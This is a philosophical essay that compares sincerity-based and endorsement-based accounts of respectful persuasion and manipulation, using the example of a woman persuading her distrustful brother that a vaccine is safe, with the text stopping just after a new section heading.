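# Respecting another person's epistemic agency when persuading them: what endorsement-based accounts require

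## Persuasion, epistemic agency and the question of respect

Philosophers have usually treated persuasion as the respectful alternative to force and trickery. The ethics of persuasion is the study of when it is in fact respectful. A persuader can say only true things, and mean them, and still treat the other person badly, for instance by choosing the facts, the moment or the messenger only to get the desired result. The subject belongs partly to ethics and partly to epistemology, the theory of knowledge and belief, because persuasion can threaten a person's standing as someone who makes up their own mind.

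Suppose Mara wants to persuade her brother Theo that a vaccine is safe. She relies on trial data and the assessments of health agencies. Theo distrusts the agencies. To judge whether a medicine is safe, he asks people he knows who have taken it and weighs what they report. His distrust may have a wider cause. McKenna (2025), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, traces much vaccine hesitancy to a lack of trust in scientific institutions, and that lack of trust to failings, sometimes very serious, by the institutions themselves.

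Suppose that the vaccine is safe and that Mara will tell Theo nothing false. What else does she owe him when she chooses how to persuade him? She can give him the reasons that convinced her, which come from sources he discounts, or she can pass on the experiences of people he trusts, which she thinks prove very little.

### Persuasion and rational persuasion

McKenna uses Daniel O'Keefe's definition of persuasion as a successful and intentional effort to influence someone's mental state through communication, where that person has "some measure of freedom". Mara has persuaded Theo only if she deliberately tried to change his view and her effort changed it in the way she intended. If he overhears her talking to a friend and changes his mind, she has influenced him without persuading him. The freedom condition distinguishes persuasion from coercion, indoctrination and manipulation, but McKenna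 offers no theory of what freedom amounts to here. An account of respect still has to explain it.

Rational persuasion is narrower. Mitchell and Douglas (2024), in *Wrongful rational persuasion online*, give four conditions that are jointly sufficient for it. Where A is the persuader, B the target and α an attitude such as a belief, A rationally persuades B if:

1. A causes B to adopt α;
2. A does this only by giving B reasons for α;
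3. B adopts α because B recognises at least some of those reasons;
4. A intends all of this.

The second condition excludes hypnosis, as well as threats and bribes, which give B a motive but no evidence. The third excludes cases where A's attempt changes B's mind only by a lucky, indirect route. If Mara's lecture merely irritates Theo into asking a nurse he knows, and the nurse convinces him on other grounds, Mara has not rationally persuaded him.

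"Giving reasons" is harder to define than it looks. McKenna describes a film that shows conditions on factory farms with almost no commentary. The film states no argument, yet a viewer who comes to think factory farming is wrong has responded to moral reasons, and no less rationally than someone who read those reasons as premises. McKenna concludes that how someone tries to persuade and whether the resulting change of mind is rational are separate questions. A well-argued message can also persuade someone irrationally, if they accept it merely because it suits their politics.

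Respect is a separate question. George Tsai, whose work McKenna discusses, imagines a father, Peter, who bombards his daughter Claire with arguments for going to law school when she is considering graduate study in philosophy. The arguments may be good, and Claire may be rational to accept them. But they come from her father, before she has had the chance to engage with the choice directly, so she faces a pressure that the reasons alone would not create. Tsai concludes that Peter limits her exercise of epistemic agency. Mitchell and Douglas likewise argue that rational persuasion can be pro tanto wrong, meaning that something is wrong with it even if other considerations outweigh that wrong. Meeting the four conditions would therefore not show that Mara had treated Theo as she should.

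### Epistemic agency and epistemic process

Epistemic agency is a person's capacity to settle what to believe by their own inquiry and reasoning. The word "agency" can mislead, because people do not seem able to believe things at will. If Mara offered Theo money to believe that the vaccine is safe, he could say he believed it but could hardly make himself believe it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on agency distinguishes direct control over belief, which is very controversial, from indirect control, which hardly anyone disputes. People exercise indirect control when they shape their beliefs by doing research, evaluating evidence and considering opposing opinions. The entry also reports Pamela Hieronymi's view that a person exercises a distinct kind of agency whenever they settle whether to believe something.

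Olson (2015), in *A Case for Epistemic Agency*, locates epistemic agency in the power to change one's own ways of forming beliefs. In Olson's example, Campbell wants to talk to whisky enthusiasts on their own terms. He reads tasting notes, learns the jargon and pays attention while drinking, until he can tell the age and region of a scotch that he could once only distinguish from rye. He never chooses to believe any particular thing. Hilary Kornblith, a sceptic about epistemic agency, objects that nobody controls the low-level processes by which reasons produce beliefs. Olson grants this but replies that people do control reflection and deliberation, which alter how their beliefs form. This modest control is enough for the ethics of persuasion, because a persuader can interfere with Theo's inquiries, or with his weighing of what he finds, whether or not belief itself is ever voluntary.

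A person exercises this agency through their epistemic process, meaning the methods, standards and sources of trust by which they form and revise beliefs. Kawall (2024), in *Epistemic Autonomy and the Shaping of Our Epistemic Lives*, includes the choice of "methods, sources, and processes of belief formation" among the things that an epistemically autonomous person governs. Mara gives most weight to controlled comparison and institutional review, while Theo gives most weight to first-hand report and his own sense of who is reliable. *Bootstrapping and Persuasive Argumentation* defines persuasion via trust as the case in which one person believes a claim because another person uttered it. Mara has run no trials herself, so she depends on this sort of trust about as much as Theo does. They differ over whom to trust and how much a trustworthy report can establish.

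Theo can be wrong about the vaccine without losing any epistemic agency. In *On Exercising Epistemic Agency*, Simion argues that people can exercise this agency and still reach false conclusions, drawing on Jennifer Lackey's work on false confessions. Some interrogators wear suspects down through isolation and lack of sleep. Others lie to a suspect who has good grounds to trust them, and he reasons well from false premises to the false conclusion that he committed the crime. Simion counts the deceived suspect as exercising epistemic agency because his capacity to respond to evidence is unobstructed. The exhausted suspect's capacity is blocked, so his confession is not an exercise of it. The deceived suspect also shows why respect must require more than leaving someone's reasoning unobstructed, since the police relied on his sound reasoning to mislead him.

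Epistemic agency is also different from being well informed. Stephen John, writing on science communication, has argued that a scientist may be justified in giving a policymaker a spuriously precise estimate if the policymaker would disregard a more honest one as too complex. The policymaker would still end up with a well-established belief about the climate. McKenna accepts that the stakes may justify this for climate change, but objects to the general view that the communicator's job is to insert true beliefs into members of the public, who are "simple repositories" for them. On that view, Theo's own assessment of the vaccine would matter only as an obstacle to inserting the true belief.

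A person can have epistemic agency and still rely heavily on other people. Kawall reports wide agreement that complete self-reliance is hardly desirable, although some philosophers have described the epistemically autonomous thinker as someone who takes nobody's word for anything. Ernest Sosa remarks that without implicit trust in our neighbours' testimony and our own memories, we would know less than Robinson Crusoe did. So Theo's habit of asking around is no sign that he has handed his thinking over to others. Kawall's notion of epistemic autonomy is more demanding than bare agency, since it is a virtue and must reliably lead to valuable results such as knowledge and understanding. Theo might lack that virtue and still have the capacity for agency, which is what Mara has to take into account.

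### Three conceptions of manipulation

Manipulation is influence that is neither coercion nor respectful persuasion, but philosophers dispute its exact definition. *Two ethical concerns about the use of persuasive technology for vulnerable people* describes a common typology in bioethics that counts everything between rational persuasion and coercion as manipulation. This category is very broad and would probably include dressing up for a job interview. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups most attempts at a better definition into three families.

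One family of accounts holds that the manipulator bypasses the target's reason. Subliminal advertising would be a pure example if it worked as people imagine. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defend a more moderate version, on which manipulation is hidden influence, meaning influence that the target is not conscious of and could not easily become conscious of. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, objects that someone can manipulate using only good arguments. In one of Gorin's cases, James manipulates his cousin Jacques entirely through Jacques's capacity to reason. James stands to inherit from Jacques, who firmly believes that life would not be worth living without God. James presents him with the most powerful arguments he can find against God's existence, intending that Jacques kill himself, and after a period of reflection Jacques does.

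Other philosophers treat manipulation as trickery. Robert Noggle's early version of this view holds that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the norms that govern them. A guilt trip is therefore like a lie, but it produces unwarranted guilt instead of a false belief. Defenders of the view disagree about whose standards decide what counts as faulty. Noggle and Claudia Mills use the manipulator's own standards, while Jason Hanna uses objective ones. The choice matters to Mara, who may be tempted to offer Theo evidence she thinks is poor for a conclusion she thinks is true. All versions of the view face the problem that nagging and peer pressure look like manipulation but need not trick anybody.

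Nagging fits more easily with the idea that manipulation is pressure too weak to count as coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a patient who takes a drug without being convinced it is the best course, because the physician has made clear that a refusal would be upsetting. But not all manipulation involves pressure, since someone who merely misdirects another person's attention puts no pressure on them. Most philosophers who write about manipulative pressure claim only that it is one form of manipulation.

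Defining manipulation as either trickery or pressure covers more cases, but doesn't explain why both count as manipulation. Anne Barnhill suggests that for many purposes in applied ethics, a definition matters less than finding the specific feature of an influence that prompted the charge of manipulation and asking whether that sort of influence is objectionable. This approach seems more useful for Mara and Theo. If Theo came to feel that his sister had manipulated him, he would want to know what she did and why before settling whether to call it manipulation.

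### Agreement, consent, acceptance and endorsement

Four attitudes that Theo might take are easy to run together here, and the rest of the subject depends on keeping them apart.

Whether he agrees with Mara's conclusion doesn't show how well she treated him. People are sometimes bullied or flattered into true beliefs, and he may still disagree after she has treated him well.

If he agrees to spend an evening talking with her about vaccines, she does not wrong him by raising the subject, but his agreement does not extend to every technique she might use to persuade him.

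Suppose Mara mentions a neighbour who had the vaccine and felt fine, and Theo accepts this as a reason to think the vaccine is safe. He can do so without knowing anything about how Mara came to mention that neighbour.

To endorse a way of being influenced is to approve of the persuader's use of the reason, given how and why they used it. If Mara had telephoned ten neighbours and passed on only the happiest report, Theo might still think the report true and relevant, and even still believe that the vaccine is safe. He could nonetheless object to how his sister used the report.

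Views about what Mara owes Theo differ on whether the test of respect concerns the persuader or the target. This report groups them under two labels, which are not the names of established schools. On a sincerity-based account, persuasion is respectful when the persuader offers reasons they accept and is honest about those reasons. This group includes the conditions for democratic persuasion proposed by Keith Dowding and, later, by Dowding and Oprea. On an endorsement-based account, persuasion is respectful when the persuader takes part in the target's own reasoning in a way the target would endorse if they knew how and why the persuader was influencing them.

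## What sincerity-based accounts require

On familiar accounts of power, anyone who can change another person's beliefs has power over that person. Mara would have power over Theo if she could change his mind about the vaccine, and a teacher would have power over every pupil who understood the lesson. In *Power and persuasion* (2015), the political scientist Keith Dowding asked whether these accounts make all deliberation simply a power game. He thought not, and his conditions for separating honest persuasion from manipulation became the starting point for a sincerity-based account that he later developed with the philosopher Alexandra Oprea.

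### Common reasons

Dowding proposed two "reliability conditions". The persuader must use common reasons, which are roughly her own reasons for holding the belief. She must also intend that she and the listener learn the truth together, or at least reach agreement about it. She therefore cannot hide considerations against her view, and she must be willing to change her mind. Dowding offered these conditions as jointly sufficient for persuasion to be neither coercive nor manipulative, though persuasion that fails one of them might still be neither.

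The requirement of common reasons answers the worry about power because it concerns what causes the listener's belief. Suppose Mara believes that the vaccine is safe because of a large trial, and Theo comes to believe it after she shows him the results. The trial explains both beliefs, and Theo's doesn't depend on what Mara wanted him to believe. If she had searched for whatever would persuade him, her wishes would explain his belief and the trial would not. She exercises power in a neutral sense either way, since she changes his mind on purpose, but that power is manipulative only if she picks her reasons for their effect.

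Dowding argues that testimony, authority and trust do not defeat this view, even though a patient who takes a doctor's word does not share the doctor's reasons. One way to accommodate them is to count a person's word as a reason in itself. If Mara and Theo both trusted the same regulator, its verdict could be their common reason even though neither had read the trials. But Theo distrusts the regulator, so Mara cannot use its verdict as a shared reason. Dowding accepts that his conditions are strict and that perhaps no actual persuasion fully meets them. He intends them as a standard for judging how manipulative an attempt at persuasion is.

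In 2021 the political theorist Gregory Whitfield raised two puzzles about common reasons, one of which is how specific a shared reason has to be. Mara and Theo share little particular evidence, but they both think that a medicine is probably safe if people in a position to know report no harm. If that general agreement is enough, Mara could offer Theo almost any report he would believe and claim to be using a common reason. If they must share the particular evidence, she can hardly persuade him. Dowding had mentioned, but not pursued, the idea that people also have reasons about reasons, and Whitfield thought it promising. Mara and Theo might agree, for example, about why first-hand reports deserve some weight, even if Mara would never rely on them herself.

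Whitfield's other puzzle is whether a persuader who has several reasons for a belief may present only one of them because it will work. Mara might have three reasons, for example, and know that one will move Theo far more than the others. If she presents only that one, everything she says is true and sincere, but she has chosen it for its effect. Requiring her to present all her reasons would rule out this kind of strategy, but it would be a heavy burden on anyone with a long list. The puzzle is awkward for Dowding because each reason passes his test on its own, so any fault lies in how she selects among them.

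Whitfield also noticed that requiring common reasons commits Dowding to the consensus side of a dispute among political liberals about how citizens should justify laws to one another. The consensus view requires reasons that all citizens share, while the convergence view requires only that each citizen have some reason to accept the law, even if no two citizens have the same one. Someone drawn to convergence might ask why Mara and Theo need a common reason if each has a good one.

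### Suitable Reasons and Testimonial Honesty

Dowding and Oprea (2024), in *Manipulation in politics and public policy*, loosened both of the original conditions. An intention to find the truth together suits citizens deliberating in a room, but it hardly fits a speaker addressing a crowd or a government writing to taxpayers. They also thought that the demand for common reasons excluded some innocent persuasion. They intend their replacements to be necessary as well as sufficient, so that influence is non-manipulative exactly when it meets both. Where A is the persuader, B the target, P a proposition and E the reasons A offers for it, the conditions are:

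1. Suitable Reasons: A also regards E as suitable reasons for A to accept P, even if A has other reasons for not accepting it.
2. Testimonial Honesty: A intends to give B relevant and truthful information, and intends not to hide information that bears on A's own intentions.

If A wants B to choose one option over another, P must also be a reason for choosing that option.

A reason is suitable if it supports P in A's opinion. It need not be decisive or among A's main reasons, and it may depend on background assumptions. For example, a teetotaller can tell a friend that a local microbrewery's beer is morally preferable to a large manufacturer's. He will drink neither, but he thinks this is a good reason for someone choosing a beer. Dowding and Oprea use this example to answer Whitfield's complaint that the original account excluded reasoning from conjecture, in which the persuader argues from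 premises that the target accepts but the persuader does not. The example only partly answers the complaint, because the teetotaller does accept the premise, even though he has no use for it himself.

They also use "reason" broadly, to cover biased evidence, a speaker's status or a description of a feeling. B need not be aware of the reason. In an experiment they cite, researchers hung one of five messages about saving energy on the doors of Californian homes. One message only explained how to do it. The others told residents that saving energy protects the environment, benefits future generations, saves money, or is something most of their neighbours already do. The message about neighbours had the largest effect on measured electricity use, yet residents rated their neighbours' habits as the least important reason. Dowding and Oprea still count those habits as a reason. Mitchell and Douglas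 define rational persuasion more narrowly, requiring the target to recognise the reason.

This notion of reasons is so broad that someone can persuade honestly with poor evidence. In one of Dowding and Oprea's examples, a woman argues that vaccination lowers the risk of catching COVID-19, on the grounds that none of her vaccinated friends has tested positive. This is poor evidence, and she gives it weight only because the examples come easily to mind. But if she believes what she reports, and she and her listener both take it as a reason, she has persuaded him without manipulating him. The same remark would be manipulative from someone who would never accept such evidence when deciding for her own family.

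Oddly, Mara's higher standards may prevent her from repeating the neighbours' stories, which she could repeat freely if anecdotes impressed her as much as they impress Theo. Whether they do depends on what she means by saying the stories prove very little. If she regards them as weak evidence, she thinks they support the conclusion, and she can offer them as long as she is honest about the rest. If she regards them as worthless, she fails Suitable Reasons by offering them.

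Testimonial Honesty concerns intentions, so a persuader who passes on a falsehood in good faith can still meet it. It does not require persuaders to disclose everything they know, since too much information can lead to worse decisions. It does rule out deliberately using facts that are true but unhelpful. For example, a newspaper might report that a food greatly increases the risk of a disease without mentioning that the risk was tiny to begin with. The condition is hardest to apply in cases of rational manipulation, where a persuader withholds true evidence for fear that it will mislead.

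Dowding and Oprea suggest that persuaders decide what is relevant by asking what information they would want if they were making the decision themselves. This is sensible advice when the two people think in similar ways, but Mara and Theo would want different information. Mara would want to know the rate of serious side effects, and Theo would want to know whether anyone on his street had fallen ill.

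### Failing one condition at a time

To show that both conditions are necessary, Dowding and Oprea look for cases that fail only one. For Suitable Reasons they use Gorin's Lucrative Suicide case, in which James argues his cousin Jacques into suicide to get an inheritance. On Dowding and Oprea's reading, James offers information that he considers truthful and relevant, and he thinks his arguments support the conclusion that God does not exist. But James also wants Jacques to choose suicide, and he fails Suitable Reasons at the step from belief to choice because he does not himself regard God's non-existence as a reason for suicide.

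This diagnosis improves on Claudia Mills's definition of a manipulator as someone who passes off bad reasons as good ones. Gorin points out that James exploits Jacques's existing belief that atheism is a good reason to die, but never presents it as one himself. Suitable Reasons still applies, because it concerns what James thinks of the reason, not how he presents it.

It is less clear that James meets Testimonial Honesty. That condition also forbids hiding information about one's intentions, and an heir who hopes that his cousin will die has presumably hidden something. To clearly meet the condition, James would have to tell Jacques about the inheritance and what he hopes will happen. Many people would still call James wicked if he did this, but I doubt that all of them would call him manipulative. A better test of whether Suitable Reasons adds anything would be a well-meaning persuader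 who argues from premises she rejects and admits it.

The junk-food seller fails in the opposite way. He tells customers that his product is nutritious, knowing that it is not. He meets Suitable Reasons because he would regard the claim as a suitable reason to buy if it were true, but he fails Testimonial Honesty because he believes it is false. He could also fail Testimonial Honesty with a true claim, for instance by praising the product's carbohydrates to customers who are not endurance athletes and do not need them.

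In another of Gorin's cases, Trust Me, a man plans to tell someone an outrageous lie in two months' time. To earn her trust, he gives her sensible advice and sound arguments, makes claims she can easily check, and criticises other people for lying. Then he has to leave the country, and he never tells the lie. He accepted every reason he gave her, and everything he told her was true. Gorin still thinks he manipulated her, and she would probably agree if she later read his journal. He violates Dowding and Oprea's conditions only because Testimonial Honesty covers hidden intentions, and he hid why he was being so helpful.

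Because the test concerns the persuader, the wording of a message cannot settle whether it is manipulative. The British tax office added a true sentence to its letters to late payers, saying that nine out of ten taxpayers pay on time. The payment rate rose by 4.5%. To judge the letter, Dowding and Oprea would investigate whether Nick Down, the civil servant responsible, considered other people's punctuality a suitable reason for paying. They would look at his published statements, his interviews and how he behaves when he receives such messages. They find it plausible that the letter passes. An identical letter from an official who did not consider this a suitable reason would fail, and its recipient would have no way of knowing.

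### The disclosure test

Some influence comes without stated reasons. A café might put healthy food at eye level, where customers are more likely to choose it, without telling them. Dowding and Oprea consider such arrangements at least mildly manipulative, because someone who discloses no reasons cannot intend to inform anyone. The café could solve the problem by putting up a sign that explains the placement. Singapore's government does something similar when it writes to citizens and permanent residents over 21 about its organ-donation policy, which enrols people unless they opt out.

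Dowding and Oprea propose a hypothetical disclosure test to measure how manipulative undisclosed influence is. The test begins with what the persuader would say if they were being truthful and relevant. A café that puts healthy food at eye level would say that it does so because people tend to pick what they see there, and because it wants them to eat well. Many supermarkets sell their best shelf space to suppliers, which Dowding and Oprea call slotting. Such a supermarket would have to say that the products at eye level are the ones whose makers bid the most.

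Half of the test is how embarrassed the persuader would be to make the statement. The café's manager could make it cheerfully, while the supermarket's manager might prefer not to. Dowding and Oprea use embarrassment as a stand-in for the distance between the persuader's actual reasons and the reasons the persuader finds acceptable, because that distance is hard to measure directly. But embarrassment is a poor measure for shameless people, who rarely feel it. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the idea of nudging, proposed that governments should avoid policies they would be unable or unwilling to defend in public. Dowding and Oprea endorse the objection that some governments are comfortable defending extremely manipulative policies. This objection seems to count against their own use of embarrassment too, since a supermarket chain may regard slotting as ordinary business and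 feel no embarrassment about it.

The other half is how the target would react to the statement. Dowding and Oprea surmise that people would feel manipulated if they disagreed with the reasons behind an influence, but not if they agreed. A customer who learns why the salad is at eye level can see the point and still choose the cake, but one who learns about slotting may feel manipulated, even though she is free to look at the lower shelves. Knowing about an influence does not always remove it. Dowding and Oprea discuss a Twitter user who knows that an algorithm promotes posts that will provoke her emotions, and who is drawn to those posts anyway.

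This half of the test already involves the target. For Dowding and Oprea, the persuader's intentions determine whether an influence is manipulative, and the target's reaction only helps to show how manipulative it is. They also consider the target when asking whether manipulation is justified. People differ in how much loss of autonomy they would accept for a gain in welfare, and Dowding and Oprea would take those preferences into account, so a mild nudge might be acceptable in Sweden but not in the United States.

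It is hard to see why the target's view should matter so much to how manipulative an act is and not at all to whether it is manipulative. If Theo's reaction to learning how Mara chose her stories is evidence of how badly she treated him, it might also be evidence that she treated him badly at all. The surmise about his reaction is also too simple, because Theo could share his sister's wish to keep him healthy and still resent how she went about it.

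### Whose standards count

In 1996 Robert Noggle argued that manipulation should be judged by the manipulator's own standards. He compared a person's beliefs, desires and emotions to levers, each with an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true and relevant, desires should fit what the person thinks they have reason to do, and emotions should draw attention to whatever matters most. A manipulator deliberately moves the levers away from those settings. Because people disagree about the ideal settings, Noggle had to choose whose standards count, and he rejected two alternatives to the manipulator's. He doubted that there is an objective standard for something like the right amount of anger. And if the target's standards counted, a persuader who did not know them could not know whether she was manipulating anyone.

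Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, states the resulting definition: A manipulates B if and only if A intentionally influences B's attitudes so that they conform less closely than they otherwise would to what A, at that time, considers ideal for B. This makes manipulation resemble lying, at least on the view that a liar need only believe the statement is false.

Werner argues that Noggle's definition fails to count some manipulators as manipulative. Noggle himself accepted that a racist who stirs up racial fear does not manipulate anyone if he sincerely thinks that they ought to be afraid. Werner imagines a racist school principal who talks down to a student from an oppressed group to frighten her and stop her thinking clearly. The principal believes that unthinking submission is ideal for her, so he does not manipulate her on Noggle's definition. The more self-serving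 a person's idea of what is good for others, the harder it is to show that they are manipulative under this definition. Werner's most extreme character, Egon, believes that other people are in their ideal condition whenever they serve his interests, so on Noggle's definition he can deceive them and play on their emotions for his own ends without ever manipulating them.

Noggle's definition can also count innocent behavior as manipulation. Suppose that, out of professional habit, the principal is more helpful and informative to the student than he thinks appropriate. He is moving her away from what he considers her ideal condition, so by this definition he is manipulating her, even though he is treating her with respect.

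Gorin objects that Noggle overlooks manipulation meant to benefit the person being manipulated. A doctor might describe a treatment's results in a way that exploits a known bias, so that a severely depressed patient makes the choice that her own considered judgement supports. The doctor is steering her towards what he thinks best, but Gorin still regards this as manipulation, though not as wrong. Noggle could reply that there are ideals for how people reach decisions as well as for what they decide. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Michael Klenk instead describes manipulators as negligent about whether their influence reveals reasons to the other person. Any violation of norms is a side effect rather than their aim. Klenk's test still concerns the persuader, but it requires more than sincerity, because Mara could believe everything she told Theo without caring whether he saw why it was true.

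Werner also thinks Noggle's account gives too little guidance to persuaders who want to behave well. To work out what is ideal for Theo, Mara might ask what she would want in his circumstances while keeping her own outlook, but that ignores how he differs from her. She might instead imagine having all his values and commitments, but then she would be applying his ideals, not her own. Noggle gives her no way to choose among the many positions between these extremes.

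Dowding and Oprea avoid some of this trouble. Mara doesn't need a theory of what is ideal for Theo to say whether she thinks a reason supports a conclusion. Egon would also violate their conditions whenever he lied or offered a reason he did not accept. But a sincere racist who openly gives his own reasons for fear would meet them, as would a salesman who has talked himself into believing his pitch. Neither condition requires persuaders to check their beliefs before passing them on.

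Dowding and Oprea let a persuader set her own outlook aside when she acts as the other person's representative. For example, a financial adviser who thinks that fossil fuels are the most lucrative investment may still not suggest them to a client with environmental concerns, because she may give advice in terms of the client's view of the world. Theo has not appointed his sister as his representative.

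Werner sees a problem with simply replacing the persuader's standards with the target's. Some people are irrationally submissive or prone to guilt, and a manipulator can exploit those weaknesses without departing from the victim's own standards. The problem with purely objective standards is that they imply one person could manipulate another by moving them towards something that both, after serious reflection, sincerely believe to be ideal. Werner finds combinations of standards more promising, though anyone who proposes one has to explain why its parts belong together. His sketch of a conscientious influencer includes a willingness to engage with the other person's reasons in open discussion.

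### What the focus on the persuader gains

Despite these difficulties, sincerity-based accounts do not need a theory of ideal rationality. Philosophers who define manipulation as bypassing reason have to decide how much bypassing is too much. If manipulation must bypass reason completely, almost nothing in ordinary life qualifies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists ten everyday tactics, including guilt trips and nagging, and notes that none completely bypasses the target's capacity to deliberate. If any non-rational influence is enough, a friend who cries while asking for help counts as a manipulator. Dowding and Oprea avoid the choice by asking what persuaders think of their own reasons. People acquire many beliefs through testimony, hearsay and habit without necessarily being manipulated. Mara can examine her own conduct without settling whether Theo's way of judging medicines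 is rational.

These accounts also work fairly well for open influence. Nagging is a problem for definitions of manipulation as hidden influence, because the target can hardly fail to notice it. On Dowding and Oprea's account, the trouble would be that the nagger offers peace and quiet as a reason for doing something, but presumably doesn't think it shows that the thing is worth doing. Guilt is a harder case. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that making someone feel guilty may not be manipulative if what they want to do is seriously immoral. A sincerity-based account can explain this, since the persuader believes the guilt is warranted. But by the same reasoning, parents with an inflated idea of what their children owe them would not be manipulating their children by making them feel guilty.

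The clearest advantage of sincerity-based accounts is in how they assign blame. The false claim that vaccines cause autism can spread through many people who sincerely believe it. On Dowding and Oprea's account, none of these people is a manipulator, but anyone who started the claim knowing it was false may have manipulated all of them. They apply the same reasoning to climate change. A former Exxon lobbyist was secretly recorded admitting that the company had fought some of the science and joined "shadow groups" to work against early efforts. A politician who repeats the resulting claims while privately accepting the science is a manipulator, but one who sincerely believes them may be a victim of manipulation.

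For similar reasons, they reject Mark White's suggestion that manipulation is less objectionable from businesses than from governments, partly because consumers expect businesses to manipulate them and guard against it. A target's skill at resisting does not change what the manipulator was trying to do.

An honest persuader can still interfere with someone's thinking. In Tsai's example, Peter wants his daughter Claire to go to law school. He presumably believes his own arguments, and he need not hide anything from her, including how much he wants her to go. He could meet both of Dowding and Oprea's conditions and still press his reasons on her too early, which is what Tsai objects to.

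## Taking part in another person's reasoning

If Peter wrongs Claire despite his honesty, he does so through the effect of his arguments on her deliberation. Endorsement-based accounts therefore begin with the target of persuasion. Their first half is the participation requirement, under which a persuader must influence the target by taking part in the target's own reasoning and then leave the target to finish it.

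### The argument for participation

The case for the requirement is short:

1. Respecting someone as an epistemic agent means treating what they believe as theirs to settle.
2. Influence that does not run through a person's reasoning settles it for them.
3. So respectful persuasion must run through the person's reasoning.

The first premise does not imply that Theo's opinion of the vaccine is as good as anyone else's, or that Mara shouldn't try to change it. Jurors have the final say on a verdict but can still get it wrong, and lawyers who argue before them don't take that decision away. Mara would take the decision away from Theo if she slipped him a drug that made him credulous, even if she then told him only the truth.

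Something like the second premise appears in John Stuart Mill, who ruled out compulsion and control as ways of getting people to act well but allowed reasoning, persuading and entreating. Cholbi (2016) notes that these remarks suggest paternalism is mainly about influencing people by less than fully rational means, not interfering with their liberty as such.

The second premise is too strong. Mara might wait until Theo has slept well before she raises the subject. Waiting could affect what he ends up believing, and it gives him no reason to believe anything, but it hardly settles the question for him. The premise is more plausible if it covers only influence that produces the belief itself, not influence that merely helps someone think.

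That distinction is not always easy to make. Dan Kahan recommends describing climate change to conservatives as an opportunity for businesses to innovate. McKenna thinks that people who change their minds in response are being rational, because the description removes a block that had kept them from appreciating the scientific evidence. This seems right if they go on to consider the evidence. If they accept the conclusion only because it now sounds like something their own side would say, they are responding to the description and not to the evidence.

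Even with a narrower second premise, the argument shows only that working through the other person's reasoning is necessary for respectful persuasion. It isn't sufficient, because in Gorin's example James argued his cousin into suicide entirely through the cousin's capacity to reason.

### The participant stance and the objective stance

In "Freedom and Resentment" (1962), P. F. Strawson contrasted two attitudes people can take towards one another. Someone who takes the participant stance towards a person is open to feelings such as gratitude and resentment, which reflect an expectation of goodwill. When someone harms us, we resent them mainly for not treating the harm as much of a reason to hold back. Someone who takes the objective stance sees the other person as something "to be managed or handled or cured or trained". Strawson thought that if you take a wholly objective stance towards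 someone, you can talk and even negotiate with them, but you can only pretend to reason with them.

Marušić and White (2018), in *How Can Beliefs Wrong?*, apply this contrast to belief. They use a scene from the film *The Talented Mr. Ripley* that Miranda Fricker had discussed as a case of epistemic injustice. In Ripley's room, Marge Sherwood finds a ring she had given to her missing fiancé, Dickie. She shows it to Dickie's father, Herbert Greenleaf, as evidence of foul play, and he replies that there is female intuition and then there are facts.

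Fricker holds that a listener should give a speaker as much credibility as the evidence supports, and that Greenleaf's prejudice makes him give Marge too little. Marušić and White think that Greenleaf instead wrongs Marge by refusing to reason with her. He explains away the fact that she finds the ring significant and never answers the question the ring raises. Marušić and White also imagine a listener who despises the speaker's ethnic group and considers its members dishonest, but who believes him this time because lying would be against his interests. She gives his statement the credence it deserves but still treats him badly.

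Mara could treat Theo in the same way. If she asks only which messages tend to work on people who distrust health agencies, she is treating his distrust as a condition to be managed. If she asks him why he distrusts the agencies, he may tell her something she has to answer.

Marušić and White call the standard that governs shared reasoning mutual answerability. When two people reason together, each offers considerations that they think the other should also accept as support for the conclusion. If one of them knows something that undermines a consideration, the other expects to hear about it, and must then either reply or think again. So neither can treat the other's beliefs merely as data. Theo does not normally treat his own belief that the vaccine is risky as evidence that it is risky, so his belief cannot serve as evidence in the reasoning he shares with Mara. She has to deal with his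 reasons for it. Marušić and White illustrate what sharing an activity involves with an example from Rae Langton, who bakes a cake with a friend and with flour, though only the friend is also baking it with her.

Endorsement-based accounts do not entail that the objective stance is always wrong. A scientist may defend a failing research programme because he can't bear to admit that his life's work has come to nothing. His colleagues may be right to discount his replies for that reason, but they still have not answered him.

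Mutual answerability is in one respect more demanding than the participation requirement. Each person must offer reasons that they think support the conclusion, so Mara cannot reason with Theo in this sense by using neighbours' stories that she considers worthless. This restores part of the sincerity-based account. The participation requirement by itself allows Mara to help Theo work out what follows from standards she does not share, as a tutor does when she helps a student develop a theory that the tutor rejects.

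### Informing and steering

A persuader, unlike the tutor, wants the other person to reach a particular conclusion. Terry Price sees this as a threat to autonomy. Teachers can give students a chance to learn without trying to get them to accept anything specific, but persuaders offer reasons in order to win acceptance and may simply get people to defer to their judgement.

Galley (2026), in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, replies by distinguishing persuasion from the pursuit of deference. Someone who says "believe this because of that", without expecting the listener to see the connection, invites what Galley calls blunt deference. This is not persuasion, because persuasion aims at the listener's own appreciation of the reasons. A persuader may also want the listener to see the connection but leave no room for argument. Galley calls the result subtle deference and describes such a persuader as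 having an "authoritative air". The listener still exercises rational autonomy, but the persuader treats them only as someone to give reasons to, not as someone who can offer reasons in return. This reply depends partly on how one defines persuasion. Price could say that people who set out to persuade often produce deference even when they don't aim to, and Galley accepts that this sometimes happens.

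Mara can want Theo to reach a conclusion and still take part in his reasoning. More depends on how she decides what to tell him. She informs him if she gives him material to think with, which he might use to reach a conclusion she would not like, but she steers him if she starts from the conclusion and says whatever will bring him to it. She can choose words he will understand, or leave things out because the conversation is short, without steering him.

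One rough test is whether Mara's method would work equally well for the opposite conclusion. A catchy tune can sell either of two rival soaps, whereas the results of a trial can help her only if they support her conclusion. But the test is easy to cheat, because a persuader can steer people by choosing which facts to present. McKenna gives the example of a philosopher who seems to summarise the arguments for and against a favourite view without spin, but slants the summary heavily.

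### Testimony, films and nudges

People often form beliefs without working through an argument. If all such beliefs came from influence that bypassed reasoning, the second premise would imply that much of ordinary communication is objectionable.

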